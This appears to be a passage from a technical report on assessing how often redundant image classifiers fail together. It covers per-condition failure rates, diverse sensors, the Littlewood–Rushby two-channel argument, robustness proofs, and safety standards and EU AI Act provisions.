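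In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) add evidence about images close to those in the test. They estimate how often inputs from each region of the input space occur in use and what share of the inputs in that region the classifier gets wrong. They then combine the two to get the probability of an error on a random input. The method works with any type of classifier, so a developer could apply it to a whole ensemble.

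Gottschalk and colleagues mention cheaper sources of test data, such as simulated driving scenes and labels supplied by a strong network. Simulated scenes may differ from real ones in ways that matter. Labels from another network hide any error that network shares with the ensemble.

An overall joint failure rate can also hide dangerous conditions, so the developer should report joint failures separately for each hospital, camera or type of weather. For example, a car's two networks might both fail on 9 of 9,000 clear images and on 50 of 1,000 foggy ones. The overall joint failure rate is 0.59%, but it is 0.1% in clear weather and 5% in fog. In a place that is foggy 30% of the time, the expected rate would be 1.57%.

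Separate figures for each condition require more data. If the test includes only 300 images taken at night, finding no joint failures among them shows only that the joint failure rate at night is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A developer who calculates 95% limits for 20 conditions should also expect about one of them to be too low. The figures provide no evidence about conditions that the test left out.

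### Different sensors

Physically different sensors can reduce the overlap in errors, because a problem for one may not affect another. For example, darkness affects a camera but not radar. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains that nuclear plants apply the same principle by monitoring temperature, pressure and flow separately.

If one network receives the data from all the sensors, there is only one classifier, and the developer has to test it directly. If each sensor has its own network, the system can benefit from redundancy. But even the networks that viewed digits from five different angles failed together far more often than independent ones would, and the experiments discussed here include no similar measurement for cameras and radar.

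Software that processes the sensor data can also undo the benefit of having several sensors. Littlewood and Rushby cite the 2008 accident of an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia. A program meant to filter false spikes out of the data on the aircraft's angle to the airflow used a poor algorithm and had no separately designed backup.

### A simple second channel

Littlewood and Rushby found one case in which multiplying two probabilities is justified. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it was free of faults. Regulators instead required it to fail on no more than one in a thousand demands. A much simpler, hard-wired backup could also shut down the reactor on its own.

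The argument asks how likely it is that the backup, channel B, contains any fault that could make it fail. If B is perfect in this sense, the pair never fails. If B is imperfect, the argument assumes the worst, which is that B fails whenever channel A does. The pair can then fail only if A fails and B is imperfect:

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

The multiplication is valid because whether B has a fault does not depend on the demand, so knowing that B has a fault does not change the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand. This reasoning does not apply to the failures of two ordinary channels, because some demands are hard for both.

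Assessors do not know either probability exactly, and their estimates may depend on each other. If A fails in a test, for example, they may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for causes that could defeat both:

P(both fail) ≤ C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

They consider values of 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for A's failure rate and 10⁻² for the probability that B is imperfect. Multiplying the last two and adding C gives a total of 2 × 10⁻⁵. If further work reduced the last two to 10⁻⁴ each, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵ because of C.

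C has to cover doubts that testing cannot easily remove. British assessors commonly reject any claimed failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, and UK nuclear guidance recommends a limit of 10⁻⁵ for common-cause failures. These limits cap what a developer may claim, to allow for unknown dependence.

An assessor can also avoid estimating C by using a rule that Littlewood and Rushby describe from a follow-up paper, Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (2013). The rule multiplies the two claimed bounds and adds the doubts about them. If an assessor is 95% confident that A's failure rate is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴, the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure rate is below 10⁻⁸. The two beliefs need not be independent, but 85% confidence may be too little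 for a safety case. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

A second image network cannot normally serve as channel B. Evidence of perfection would include a precise specification and a proof that the program meets it, and nobody can specify "malignant lesion" precisely in terms of pixels. When experts disagree about an image's label, no classifier can agree with all of them. A single observed failure would also disprove perfection, and image networks make errors in almost every test.

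The second channel therefore has to do something simpler. In a car, it might be a radar rule that brakes whenever an object is closer than the stopping distance. The rule would also brake for some harmless objects, and unnecessary braking can be dangerous. For a skin-lesion classifier, it is hard to think of a rule that is both simple and useful.

Zhao and colleagues mention a related design in their framework for neural networks, in which a simpler classifier that engineers can verify takes over when the main one has low confidence. This does not help when the main classifier is confident but wrong, because the simpler one does not take over.

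A good second channel also provides no protection if the system doesn't use its output. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the aircraft used the one it rated healthier, but a fault kept that computer's commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer suppressed its alarm unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. They regard the incident as essentially a common-cause failure, because the same mistaken idea of a "healthy" computer affected both the pump controls and the alarm.

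### Guarantees against small image changes

Mathematical proofs can sometimes rule out a particular kind of failure without assuming anything about how errors are correlated. A robustness guarantee, for example, is a proof that a classifier's label for a given image stays the same under every change up to a certain size, such as a small adjustment to the brightness of each pixel.

Guarantees for individual members can be combined if the ensemble averages their probabilities. For member i, let mᵢ be the smallest lead that the correct category keeps over any other category under all the permitted changes. The lead is negative if some change can make another category more probable. The average prediction's lead is then at least

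(m₁ + m₂ + … + m_M)/M.

If the average of the members' worst-case leads is above zero, no permitted change can make the ensemble choose a wrong label. For example, if three members have worst-case leads of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, the ensemble's lead is at least 0.2, so an attacker could fool the third member but not the ensemble. This holds however similar the members are, because the average is calculated as if every member's worst case happened at the same time.

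Proving that no small change to an input causes an error is difficult for large pre-trained networks. Dong and colleagues explain that exact methods scale poorly with the size of the network and the input. Searching for harmful changes is faster, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. They prefer to estimate the proportion of small changes that cause an error, since almost no classifier withstands every change to every input.

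Such a guarantee also covers only images close to ones with known labels. A new camera, a rare disease or heavy fog usually changes an image far more than the proof allows. If the ensemble already misclassifies an image, a proof that the predicted label is stable offers no protection.

### Standards and law

Long-established safety standards treat dependent failures separately. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sets four levels of required reliability, and its guidance uses the β factor to account for dependent failures in redundant channels. Zhang and Li noted in 2019 that the version then in force did not recommend AI techniques and so could not be used to verify safety software based on neural networks.

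ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in cars, requires a safety case, a structured argument that the system meets its safety requirements. It lets a developer divide a strict requirement between redundant parts if an analysis shows that those parts are sufficiently independent. That would be hard to show for two networks adapted from one checkpoint. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles.

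Littlewood and Rushby write that in aviation, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and critical functions are typically limited to 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, so certification relies heavily on how engineers develop and check the software. Experts from several certification authorities doubt that careful development alone provides enough confidence, so they have also suggested using separately designed versions or simple designs.

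The European Union's AI Act covers redundancy in more general terms, requiring high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults (European Commission, *Article 15*). Under Article 15, robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", including backup or fail-safe plans. Providers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but the article does not require them to measure joint failures or show that redundant parts fail independently.

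Recital 75, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75* page, gives examples of fail-safe plans. One is a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when an anomaly occurs or the system is outside its intended limits. An alarm that sounds when the classifiers disagree could serve this purpose, but it would miss the errors they share.

These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The later date generally applies to diagnostic classifiers that need outside approval as medical devices. The requirements were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. Work on the standards is continuing, according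 to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The standards could specify what evidence a provider needs when a safety argument relies on redundancy.

The same regulation requires the EU's aviation rules to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had already proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply those specifications to individual areas of aviation.
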